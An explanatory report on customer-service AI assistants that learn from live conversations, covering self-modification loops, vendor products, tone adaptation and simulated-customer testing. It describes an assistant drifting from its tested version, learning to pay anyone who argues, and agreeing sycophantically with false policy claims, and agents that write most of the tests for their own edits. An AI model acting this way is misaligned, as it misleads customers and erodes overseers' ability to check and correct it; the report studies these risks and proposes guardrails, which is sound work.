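# Customer-service AI that learns from live conversations: how it can go wrong and what guardrails it needs

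## What it means for a customer-service assistant to learn while in service

A customer-service assistant is an AI system that talks with a company's customers and may act for them, for example by issuing refunds. It runs on a large language model, a program that produces text using weights, which are numbers set by training. Some assistants stay as they were when the company tested them, while others learn on the fly, meaning that their conversations change them in lasting ways while they remain in service. If the assistant itself, or another AI agent working on it, decides what to change, the learning is also self-modification.

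An invented example of an online shop's refund desk illustrates the difference. The shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of delivery. Its assistant can look up orders and pay refunds of up to $100, and staff handle larger ones. On 5 April a customer writes that her $60 kettle, ordered on 1 March and delivered on 10 March, has a cracked lid. The assistant counts from the order date, gets 35 days and refuses the refund. She objects that the parcel came late. The assistant looks up the delivery date, counts 26 days, apologises and pays the refund, and she gives the conversation five stars.

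In the usual cycle, a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it. The shop then adds its own instructions, tests the whole system and puts it in front of customers. The assistant doesn't learn from its conversations, so it repeats the same miscount with later customers whose parcels are late, until somebody at the shop spots the problem and schedules a fix.

With a learning cycle, the kettle conversation changes the assistant slightly before the next customer uses it. Nobody has to find the miscount among thousands of transcripts, but the version in service is no longer quite the one anybody tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a sequence on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a loss of "last-mover advantage": safety work comes last in a frozen model, so later learning can't erode it, whereas an agent that keeps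 learning gradually makes its own safety evaluation out of date.

### The loop in symbols

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give the learning step a compact form. Write θ for everything that determines how the assistant behaves: the model, the memory (stored text from earlier conversations that the software puts before the model in later ones), the tools, such as the command that pays a refund, and the workflow, meaning the order of steps and the rules for handing over to staff. Write τ for the full record of one conversation, lookups and payments included. Write r for the feedback on it, which can be a number or a piece of text. Then

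θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

where θ′ is the assistant after the update and f is whatever procedure turns experience into change. (The survey has Π in place of θ.) An assistant that never learns is the special case in which f returns θ untouched.

Over many conversations the formula becomes a chain, θⱼ₊₁ = f(θⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ), and the designer looks for an f that makes the total

U(θ₀, T₀) + U(θ₁, T₁) + … + U(θₙ, Tₙ)

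as large as possible, where U scores how well the assistant of the moment handles task T. Each update starts from the result of the one before, so a bad lesson from Monday is part of the starting point on Tuesday. The sum also contains no term for the distance from θ₀, the version that passed its tests. Unless the designer builds such a term into U or into f, nothing in the mathematics keeps the assistant near it. Gradual movement away from the tested version is drift, and it needs no fault in the software, only a score that happens to rise in that direction.

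In the kettle example, θ contains the instruction "refund faulty goods within 30 days" before the conversation, but doesn't specify when the 30 days begin. The record τ holds the messages, the two lookups and the $60 payment, and r is five stars. f has to produce a change from these, but they fit more than one. Both "count the 30 days from delivery" and "if a customer disputes the deadline, pay" would have led to the right answer at once. The first is the shop's policy, while the second gives money to anyone who argues. Choosing between them takes information from outside the conversation and its rating, such as the shop's written policy. More ratings may not help much, because a customer who argues her way to a refund she had no right to will probably leave five stars too.

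*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, divides f into steps. The conversation leaves a trace, and an evaluation returns feedback. A proposal mechanism then drafts a set of candidate updates. A selection policy picks one or none of them, and a last step commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the choice. Selection uses both an estimate of how useful a candidate is and the evidence that it is safe and authorised. The survey treats these separately because success in one place shows that an update is useful there but doesn't authorise wider use. "Pay if the customer disputes the deadline" would score very well on usefulness, and only the check for safety and authorisation could stop it. Chen and colleagues add that passing this check shows only that an update complies with the controls in place at the time, which may leave out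 things the company or its customers need.

### What ends with the conversation and what stays

Many of the assistant's adjustments don't change θ. Once the customer has corrected it, the assistant counts from the delivery date for the rest of the chat. If she writes in short, irritated sentences, its replies may get shorter. These adjustments depend on the text of the current conversation and disappear when it closes. Gao and colleagues exclude such changes. They require an update to have a persistent effect on how the agent acts, as opposed to following an instruction for the moment, and to come from the agent's own experience. A practical check is to open a new conversation, ask the same question, and see whether the earlier conversation affects the answer.

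Some cases are borderline. The refund leaves an entry in the shop's order database, which the assistant will find if the customer writes again in June. Chen and colleagues count such records as part of the environment, not the agent's own adaptive state. They also treat an assistant that only searches a fixed set of help articles as a neighbouring case. Their subject clearly includes an assistant that writes or revises articles and later relies on them.

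According to the survey, the same content may be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a stored memory and critical once it becomes a workflow rule. "The parcel was late, so the refund is due" was true of one kettle on 5 April. If the assistant stores it without the dates, it becomes a claim about late parcels in general, and a customer whose parcel came a day late could use it in August to claim a refund.

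### Where a lasting change can sit

The kettle lesson could end up in the assistant's memory, in its instructions and workflow, or in its weights.

When the assistant learns through memory, a process writes a short note after the conversation and files it. When a later conversation looks similar, a search retrieves the note and adds it to the model's input, leaving the weights unchanged. The shop might file the note under this one customer ("parcel of 1 March arrived late") or in a pool used for all customers ("check the delivery date before refusing").

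Instructions are the same text that starts every conversation, and the workflow is the sequence of steps around the model. An employee or an AI agent could change "within 30 days" to "within 30 days of delivery" in the instructions, or add a workflow step that looks up the delivery before any refusal. Gao and colleagues group instructions with memory, as context for the model. At a refund desk, instructions are more like the workflow, since the shop maintains both and both apply to every customer.

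Changing the weights means further training. The developer gathers many rated conversations and adjusts the weights so that replies like the well-rated ones become more likely. The kettle lesson is one small influence among thousands and isn't written down anywhere, so testing may be the only way to tell which of the two readings it strengthened. The coding tool Cursor trains a model on live use, and Intercom has trained its own customer-service model, Fin Apex.

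| Where the change sits | How fast | Can people read it? | How to undo it | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Seconds after a conversation | Yes, note by note | Delete the note; later notes that drew on it remain | One customer or all, depending on the filing |
| Instructions and workflow | Minutes to days, mostly for tests and approval | Yes, by comparing two versions | Restore the earlier version | Normally every customer |
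| Weights | Often days | Hardly | Load an earlier copy, losing every lesson since | Everyone whom the retrained model serves |

The column on undoing deserves some caution. Restoring last week's instructions is quick, but it does not reverse the refunds that the assistant paid in the meantime. Similarly, deleting a bad note from the assistant's memory does not remove later notes that it influenced, and Chen and colleagues found little work on repairing those.

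The LessWrong post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also sorts changes by three properties, regardless of where the changes are made. Updates are bounded if the agent can move only so far from the version its makers evaluated, and unbounded if it can drift arbitrarily far. They are legible if people can inspect what the agent has learned, and inscrutable if they can't. Memories can be individual, belonging to one copy of the agent, or shared among many. Each property is a matter of degree. The post rates every risk it discusses as much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable. Sharing inscrutable memories among many copies makes the risks more severe still.

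Learning stored as text is easier to oversee in most ways than learning stored in a model's weights. People can read the files to see whether an agent's aims have changed, notice when a lesson spreads from one copy of the agent to another, and delete the memories if its behaviour strays too far. The one exception, according to the post, is that files are easy to copy, so what an agent has learned can spread without anyone moving the weights.

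Where a change is stored does not determine whether it has these properties. The post acknowledges that people may be able to interpret some weight changes. Conversely, a refund desk that writes one note per conversation soon has a hundred thousand readable notes, but no employee has read more than a few. Bounds also need separate work. An update can rewrite the $100 limit if it exists only as a line in the instructions, but no lesson can change it if the payment software enforces it.

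### What companies say they do

Most of what the public knows about learning loops in commercial products comes from the companies that sell them, and these companies claim more than they explain. Upadhyay (2026), Zendesk's president of product, writes in *The future of service belongs to self-improving AI* that automation is becoming "self-learning" and that outcomes "improve with every interaction", which could easily suggest a model that changes itself after each chat. The research firm Forrester judged in *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* that Zendesk had yet to prove the true autonomy of its learning loop. Salesforce, the business-software company, also advertises "self-learning AI agents", but it describes the mechanism, which fits the second row of the table. Its software searches past support cases for gaps in the service, then builds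 and tests new workflows to fill them, under human controls.

Sierra, which builds customer-service assistants for large companies, uses two AI agents to improve them. According to Sierra's *Explorer*, the first agent, also called Explorer, scans every customer conversation in the background and delivers a weekly briefing on what has changed and why, with recommendations that the client can apply "in one click". The click starts the second agent, Ghostwriter, which builds and edits assistants. Sierra describes a sportswear brand whose satisfaction score was slipping. Explorer traced the decline to an assistant that handled one kind of exchange too aggressively, and the score recovered after the brand adjusted the assistant. This is a vendor's anecdote about an unnamed client, with no figures or comparison group, but it illustrates the kind of change at issue, in which thousands of conversations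 alter how the assistant treats every customer.

It is less clear how much a person decides in this arrangement. Sierra's *Agents as a Service* describes Ghostwriter testing improvements in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and then preparing them "for review". But the next sentence describes the whole cycle of analysing, improving, testing and shipping as happening "automatically", which does not settle whether anyone must agree to a change before it goes live. In Sierra's most recent account, *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), dated 23 November, the client defines goals and guardrails while Ghostwriter builds, tests and deploys. The wording is milder for improvements after launch, where Ghostwriter reviews conversations, spots opportunities and suggests experiments.

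*Toward Self-Improving Agents*, a Salesforce post from July 2026, describes a system that changes an agent's configuration while the model's weights stay frozen. The owners first define success and set limits, such as no policy violations. Software then measures current performance, looks for the causes of failures, changes part of the configuration and tests the result in simulation. It keeps a change only if outcomes improve and no limit is broken, then repeats the process. By default it uses greedy search, which accepts the first improvement it finds. Every fix that passes becomes a permanent test for later changes. Salesforce's argument for freezing the weights is that people can see, test and undo every change made outside the model, and that a failed experiment wastes seconds instead of days of retraining.

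Salesforce also ranks the kinds of change by maturity. It considers changes to context, meaning what the agent retrieves and remembers, ready for production. Routing, where the system builds specialised branches and sends each case to the best fit, is well supported by research but has a shorter record in service. Automatic rewriting of the workflow is still at the research stage. The post offers little evidence from customer service. It opens with two imaginary teams, and its only production example with figures is DoorDash's system for labelling food. *Sessions at Dreamforce 2026*, the programme for Salesforce's September conference, lists Air India as having deployed a Salesforce "Learning Engine" under a "human-governed" cycle. The listing gives no results.

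Salesforce's design lets a company require human approval at any stage, but does not make it mandatory. The post recommends deciding by the number of agents. Checking by hand can work for one or two, while at ten to a hundred "governed autonomy becomes a must". Kore.ai, another maker of business agents, has gone further towards automation. *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports on Autoloop, a product released on 7 October that keeps adjusting agents after launch to meet targets set by the business. It scores each proposed change against all the targets together, so that a cost saving cannot hide a loss of safety, and rewrites only the part of the agent responsible for a missed target. Going by the company's description, Autoloop comes fairly close to the fully autonomous self-evolution that Gao and colleagues had called an aspiration and not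 yet the norm a year earlier.

Decagon, a competitor of Sierra's, is moving in the same direction. In June, *Introducing Duet Autopilot* (Jiang, 2026) announced a product that lets a client's agent "self improve". According to *Should Your AI Agent Get Its Own AI Agent?*, from the trade outlet CXM, each change arrives as a numbered version with the problem, the test results and the exact edits, and a person approves it before customers see it. By Decagon's count, its Duet agent made 54% of all edits to clients' agents in one week and wrote 81% of the test simulations, so the same software drafts most of the changes and writes most of the tests for them. In a later post, Decagon says it expects oversight to shift from judging single changes to setting the right objectives and thresholds at the outset.

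That would replace the person in the selection step with a list of conditions written in advance. At the refund desk, a manager who reads each edit would very likely delete "if a customer disputes the deadline, pay". A manager who has only set thresholds will catch it if one of the simulated customers wrongly disputes the deadline.

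## Adapting tone without changing the answer

Tone is the wording, length and warmth of an answer. Substance is whether the customer qualifies for a refund, how much she gets, which facts the assistant gives her and whether she can reach a person. If the customer with the kettle is irritated, the refund desk's assistant can apologise sooner and skip the pleasantries, but the shop still owes her $60.

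A change in tone outlasts the chat if the assistant saves a note that the customer is short-tempered, or if someone rewrites its instructions because customer satisfaction is falling. A misjudgement about tone then affects later conversations too.

### From a message to a changed reply

Salesforce's *Reading the Room* divides the process into perception, interpretation and interaction. First, the assistant collects signals such as hedging words ("I guess"), punctuation ("Fine." as against "Fine!"), typing speed and repeated contacts. One short reply means little, but three increasingly terse ones suggest frustration. Next, it interprets the signals in context. "Sure, that works" is more likely to express resignation than contentment if the customer has just explained her problem for the third time. Finally, the assistant acknowledges the feeling, adapts its style or hands the conversation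 over to a person.

Phone assistants usually convert the caller's speech into text first. The language model then works from the transcript, which leaves out hesitation, strain and pauses. Newer "voice-native" models take in the sound directly.

Salesforce also advises companies to use emotional signals only during the conversation and not to build profiles from them. For an assistant with a memory this is a real restriction, because a note that a customer is angry would colour every later chat with her, even if the reading was wrong. (Some laws also restrict emotion recognition, a matter for the section on legal duties.)

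### How often the reading is wrong

Transcripts are a poor guide to frustration when people say little. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) studied calls between eye patients and a clinical voice agent already in service, where about 59% of patients' turns were one or two words long. Human annotators, who could listen to the calls, marked 39 one-word turns as frustrated. Five models working from the transcript each flagged only three or four of them. The annotators also heard frustration in "Some of the time" in one call but not in another, though the transcribed words were the same.

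Audio helped some models when the prompt told them to attend to delivery. With that prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39, compared with 4 when it got the same neutral instruction for sound and text. Over turns of all lengths, two Gemini 2.5 models gained only 3 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly worse with audio than with the transcript. Michael and colleagues picked calls likely to contain frustration, so the counts don't show how common it is. Patients answering a clinic's questions may also be terser than shoppers with a complaint.

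*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) tested eight voice-native models on synthetic speech that paired calm or frustrated wording with a calm or frustrated voice. When only the voice was frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips as frustrated. Human listeners judged 65.3% of a sample correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The frustration in these clips was mild, and seven of the eight models recognised strong acted anger in at least 73% of clips. A phone assistant built on such models would probably detect a furious caller but miss a mildly frustrated one who uses calm words. Even specialised systems struggle with natural speech. *MEDUSA* (2025) won a competition to classify it by emotion with an accuracy of 43%.

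Emotion detectors also make more errors on some dialects than on others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on tweets in General American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). For the AAVE tweets, the reference was the judgement of African American speakers of the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular detector, labelled as angry 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE. The false-alarm rate of GPT-based models also more than doubled on AAVE. The tweets are over ten years old and only three annotators set the AAVE reference, but neither limitation easily explains so large a gap.

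Models also do worse in languages other than English. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) cites GPT-4 scores of about 84% in English and 67% in languages with little training data, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) found models better at judging emotional responses in English and Spanish than in Chinese, Japanese or Swahili.

A misreading does little harm if it only makes an apology longer. But if it decides who reaches a person quickly, or whom the assistant treats as hostile, the same error rates lead to unequal service.

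### What a better tone can achieve

The best field evidence comes from human agents with AI help. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced a generative AI assistant. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. However, a person still sent every reply, and faster solutions may have calmed customers as much as better phrasing did.

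Experiments with automated agents have produced conflicting results. In *No Hard Feelings*, participants tried to resolve a service problem with a voice assistant that either expressed empathy or didn't. Empathy raised satisfaction and reduced verbal aggression, especially when the service failed. Researchers at the University of South Florida (2026) found the opposite in three experiments with chatbots that acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative feelings. Customers often felt that the chatbot had overstepped, and they reacted worse. The difference could come from the channel or from the mirroring, but neither study shows which.

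Customers were more satisfied after conversations where the agent acknowledged their feelings, according to figures from the vendor Level AI reported by CX Dive. The size of the difference depended partly on "how much the agent can actually do about the outcome", which suggests that sympathy works best alongside a remedy. These are correlations, and agents may find it easier to be kind when they have good news.

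### Whether warmth costs accuracy

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies more warmly while keeping their content. They trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations, then compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

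The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. When users expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger did not significantly change the gap, which is somewhat reassuring for handling complaints. When users stated a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat, the gap was 11 points, and it was 12.1 points when they also expressed emotion.

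The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, apart from a drop in Llama-8b's knowledge score, so a company that relied on such tests would have missed most of the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals to 13 points below, which suggests that the warm style, rather than retraining itself, caused the extra errors. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be, though errors still rose by up to 14 points in one model when users stated false beliefs.

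Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth itself causes the decline in accuracy in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and added a control missing from the earlier experiment, in which models were trained on the original replies with no change of tone. Training on the original replies lowered performance at least as much as training on warm ones. On school mathematics, for instance, it cut one model's score from 0.82 to 0.55, while warm training cut it to 0.59. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long chats in training and short factual questions in the test.

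The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and models of about 8 billion parameters, a size at which Ibrahim and colleagues had also seen some general damage. A mismatch in the data can hurt a small model, but that doesn't explain why the larger models got worse with warm replies and not with cold ones. Shi and colleagues' second experiment also counts against uniform warmth. They trained on 4,803 examples closer to the test tasks, once with only warm replies and once with a tone fitted to the task: direct for mathematics, firm against false claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On a test of honesty under pressure, all three models scored lower after the uniformly warm training than before it (one fell from 0.50 to 0.27), and all three did better with the fitted tone than with the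 warm one.

So warmth itself probably does cause errors, to a degree that depends on the model, the training data and the task. The strongest model in either experiment was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which is not a frontier model in 2026. The questions also had little to do with refund policy. An assistant with the order and the rules in its input needs to recall less, which may protect it from some of these errors. The finding on false beliefs applies more directly, since customers asking for refunds often say things like "your colleague told me I had 60 days."

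### Where tone leaks into substance

An assistant that matches an angry customer's tone can make the dispute worse. In the buyer–seller disputes analysed by *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), both sides grew angrier when sellers answered anger with anger, and the dispute ended in an impasse. Mrkšić (2025), chief executive of PolyAI, which sells voice assistants, writes in *How tone-shifting tech is improving employee and customer experiences* that the company's agents become more empathetic when they detect frustration and won't match an irritated tone, but he gives no data.

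Sympathy brings a different risk, because customers may take it for an admission or a promise. An assistant can say "I'm sorry you had to wait" without conceding anything, but "I'm sorry we lost your parcel" is an admission of a fault that nobody has checked, and "we'll make this right" sounds like an offer of money. In the simulated complaints in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), the software playing the customer treats any clear promise by the agent as a commitment by the company. Salesforce's own support assistant follows a safer pattern. According to EMARKETER's *Salesforce proves empathy at scale beats pure automation*, it responds to an outage with "I'm so sorry, that's terrible, let me get you through" and passes the customer to a person. The assistant promises only a transfer, which it can deliver.

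Agreement with a false claim can follow from the same urge to soothe. If the customer insists on a 60-day limit, "You're right, I'm sorry for the confusion" calms her and misstates the policy. Instructions alone don't reliably prevent this. Under the best of eight prompts that Shi and colleagues tried, GPT-4o-mini still gave the sycophantic answer in 89% of test cases. (Customer ratings can teach the same habit, as the section on rewards explains.)

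Customers who push may also get better terms. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) tested four models on simulated returns under ambiguous clauses of Amazon's policy. Neurotic and extraverted customers got slightly more favourable results and agreeable ones slightly less favourable, but the correlations were tiny, at most 0.11. The assistant's manner had a clearer effect. In all four models, agents with a "very helpful" persona refused fewer refunds than "direct" ones. An employee who adds "be very helpful" to the instructions, perhaps only to change the tone, also changes how much the shop pays out.

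Anger does not always work, though. In the simulated bargaining of *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), angry buyers won larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal. An assistant can also calm a customer without giving in. *EIBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who demands a full refund 35 days after purchase, under a 14-day policy, and threatens bad reviews. A model not trained in managing emotions kept repeating the policy, and the customer grew angrier. A model with that training named the customer's feeling, asked what was really wrong and offered a fix within the policy, which the customer accepted.

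### One claim in three tones

A paired test shows whether tone has leaked into the answer. Suppose the shop refunds the delivery charge if a parcel arrives more than three days after the promised date. A customer paid $9 for delivery by 2 June, and the parcel came on 8 June. The tester writes her claim in three ways:

- "Hello, my parcel came on 8 June instead of 2 June. Could I have the delivery charge back, please?"
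- "You said 2 June and it came on 8 June! Give me my delivery charge back NOW."
- "Hello, parcel is come 8 June but promise was 2 June. I want back the money of delivery."

Each version contains the same dates and the same request, and the order data are identical.

| | Polite | Angry | Non-native English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (may differ) | Friendly, full sentences | Refund first, then a brief apology | Short sentences, no idioms |
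| Eligibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount | $9 | $9 | $9 |
| Facts | Six days late, limit three | Six days late, limit three | Six days late, limit three |
| Access to a person | Same offer, same queue | Same offer, same queue | Same offer, same queue |

This claim is valid, so an assistant that pays any angry customer would pass. The test therefore needs a second case in which the parcel came on 4 June, two days late, and the right answer is no. In either case, the assistant would fail if it gave a $5 voucher only in the angry version.

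One run per version isn't enough, because models vary even when the message doesn't. In *DRIP-R*, two runs of the same model on the same ambiguous case ended in the same outcome between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. Say the tester runs each version of the invalid claim 100 times, and the assistant wrongly pays the polite customer 4 times and the angry one 13 times. The gap is 9 percentage points, and its standard error is

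√(0.04 × 0.96/100 + 0.13 × 0.87/100) ≈ 0.039,

or about 4 points, so chance alone would seldom produce it. With 20 runs each, the same rates would mean roughly one wrong payment against three, which is indistinguishable from noise.

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) uses a measure that suits a large set of claims, the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of versions that get different decisions. Three versions of a claim make three pairs, so if only the angry customer gets paid, two of the three flip. The flip rate doesn't show who gained, so the tester should also report payments by version. The paper applied it to models that grade human agents, changing details such as the agent's name or politeness in 3,000 real transcripts. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the verdicts flipped, depending on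 the model, and telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. A second model checked that each rewrite had kept its meaning, which is worth doing for the non-native version too.

Access to a person is the difficult row in the table, because tone detection is partly meant to prompt the offer of a handover. But if detected anger triggers the offer, a polite customer with the same problem waits longer, and so does one whose frustration the detector misses. The shop can instead base the offer on facts, such as a second failed attempt, a claim above the assistant's $100 limit or a plain request for a person. The assistant can still adapt the wording of the offer to the customer's tone.

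The workflow can also help separate the decision from the tone. One step receives the order data, the policy and a neutral summary of the request, and returns a decision: eligible, $9, six days late. A second step receives the customer's own message and words the reply around that decision. Ordinary software then checks the amount and dates in the reply against the record and pays only what the record allows. The summary is the weak point, because a model that misreads "promise was 2 June" passes the error to the first step in neutral language.

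Tests with scripted messages also miss problems that build up over a conversation. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked real people to complete simulated retail tasks, such as returning an order, with an assistant running on GPT-4o. The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was almost 19 percentage points among those aged 55 and over. Differences between young participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant. A refund desk could pass every scripted pair and still serve some customers worse, so it also needs tests with people who write and speak the way its customers do.

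## Trying out alternative replies in simulation

Some assistants draft several replies to a customer's message and test each one on a user simulator, a model that plays the customer. The assistant then sends the draft that gets the best reaction. Companies use the same method between conversations to decide whether an update improves the assistant. In both cases, the quality of the choice depends on how closely simulated customers resemble real ones. The winning option's score is also likely to be too high, because picking the highest of several uncertain scores favors those that were overestimated.

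### From drafts to a choice

Suppose the customer with the kettle writes again on 8 April: "Still no money. What's going on?" The shop sent her $60 on 5 April, and her bank can take seven days to credit it. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The assistant estimates her state from the conversation so far: she wants a date, doesn't know about the bank's delay and is losing patience.
2. It drafts several replies. Draft A reads "We sent your $60 on 5 April, and your bank should credit it by 12 April." Draft B reads "I'm so sorry about this! We're on it, and you'll have your money very soon."
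3. The simulator receives the estimated state and one of the drafts, and writes the customer's next message. The assistant's model answers, and the two continue for a few turns. This happens several times for each draft, because the simulated customer reacts differently each time.
4. A scoring step rates every simulated conversation, for instance with 1 if the customer ends up satisfied and 0 if she doesn't.
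5. The assistant sends the draft with the highest average and may store the result as a lesson.

In symbols, let s be the conversation so far, a a draft, c₁ to cₙ its simulated continuations and R the score. The assistant computes

Q(a) = [R(s, a, c₁) + … + R(s, a, cₙ)] / n

for every draft and sends the one with the largest Q(a). This approximates the ideal rule given by Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space*, which averages over everything the customer might say next and adds the value of the best conversation that could follow.

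Simulating future turns is useful because a reply can please a customer at first and cause trouble later. But *CollabLLM* (2025) caps the number of simulated turns to save computing. If a simulation of the refund chat stops after three turns, it ends before the refund promised "very soon" is overdue, so Draft B may still earn a thank-you and a full score.

Storing a simulation's result makes its mistakes permanent. In *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), the model drafts several replies and simulates a set number of steps ahead for each. An evaluator's scores then become preference data for training. If the simulated customer wrongly favors a reply, the assistant learns to write more like it. Salesforce advises that generated output should rarely become persistent memory without verification in an external environment.

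### During a conversation or between conversations

A customer waiting in a chat expects an answer within seconds. Simulating ten drafts, with five continuations each and three further exchanges per continuation, takes 300 calls to a language model. The continuations can run in parallel, but the turns within each must be generated in order. An early method, from *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (2023), used a language model to simulate someone deciding whether to donate to a charity. According to Chen, Niu and colleagues, it needed 740 seconds of search per turn to plan reasonably well. Their method, SCOPE, represents a conversation as a point in a numerical space and trains small models on past conversations to predict where the point will move and what reward it will bring. It plans 70 times faster than conventional simulation.

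Another way to save work is to search over kinds of move instead of full replies. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to play both sides of the conversation and searches over predefined moves, with eight for emotional support. A solved conversation scores 1, minus 0.001 per turn. Using a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, the method beat ChatGPT and specially trained planners. The tasks were emotional support, tutoring, persuasion and price bargaining, so the result may not carry over to refund requests, where policy determines much of the outcome.

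Between conversations no customer is waiting, so the shop can test the current version and a changed one on thousands of simulated customers overnight and adopt the change if it scores better, as in the Salesforce, Sierra and Decagon products described earlier. A bad choice here affects every customer until somebody notices, rather than just one as in a live chat.

PolyAI sells a loop of this second kind. Whitehead, in *How self-learning AI agents are reshaping CX*, describes three agents. A testing agent plays a composite customer based on past conversations and talks to the customer-service agent, varying the scenarios so that the service agent can explore a wider range of solutions. A judge agent then gives preference-based feedback. All three agents keep learning, the service agent from real users and the judge from staff edits, such as a corrected answer or a change to when the assistant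 hands over a call.

PolyAI describes the testing agent, which plays the customer, as learning from real user behaviour in one passage and from the simulated conversations in another. If it learns mainly from simulations, nothing keeps its behaviour close to that of real callers. The judge has a similar weakness, because staff edits show what the company prefers, which may not be what solves the caller's problem. PolyAI gives no results for the loop.

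### tau-bench and its successors

Much of the research on simulated customers uses tau-bench, a set of customer-service tests that Sierra's researchers published in 2024. A simulated customer receives a goal, such as returning part of an order, and the assistant receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. *CAST* (2026) reports that the retail part has 115 tasks and 1,000 orders, and the airline part has 50 tasks and 2,000 reservations. The assistant passes if the database ends in the one correct state and the assistant's messages contained the required facts, whether or not the customer is satisfied.

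The successor, tau2-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports that the customer also has tools in these tasks, so the assistant has to talk the customer through some steps. The latest release includes voice conversations and banking knowledge, as *MAD-OPD* (2026) notes, and an extension called tau-trait gives the customers different personalities. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, lists faults in the original that revisions haven't fully removed: some tasks have no solution or no single right answer, and the way scores are combined makes some models look better than they are.

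### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same assistant, GPT-5.2, on all 165 retail and airline tasks of tau-bench with 451 people playing the customer, and again with 31 simulators. Seshadri and colleagues, whose dialect results appear above, did something similar with 18 retail tasks and an assistant running on GPT-4o. The people in both studies were playing a part, whereas *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used real customers. It drew on 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave the simulator the true conversation up to some point, asked for the parent's next message and compared it with what the parent had written.

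| Measure | Real people | Simulated customers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Messages containing a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Eventual non-buyers' messages showing resistance | 25.1% | 13.5% | Chen |
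| Eventual non-buyers' messages weighing the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% | Chen |

Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. They volunteer their details early and seldom get angry. Where a person writes "This is ridiculous", a simulator is more likely to politely try something else, such as offering its email address instead of the details it gave before. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8%.

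Simulated customers are also too patient. Real parents who were losing interest wrote "Busy" or "No need", while simulated parents asked about the price. The tau-bench simulator ends a conversation only when it has reached its goal, so the test never includes a customer who gives up.

Simulation also misrepresents how hard tasks are. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, when Americans took the place of simulated customers, the assistant's success rate fell from 60% to 39.0% on one group of tasks and rose from 0% to 30.8% on the group that had looked hardest. Part of that rise is probably an artefact, because those tasks were classed as the hardest using the same five simulated runs that produced the 0%. The causes of failure differed too. The customer was at fault in 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, but in only 40.0% of 45 failed simulated ones. A shop that studied only simulated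 failures would therefore spend too little effort on misunderstandings.

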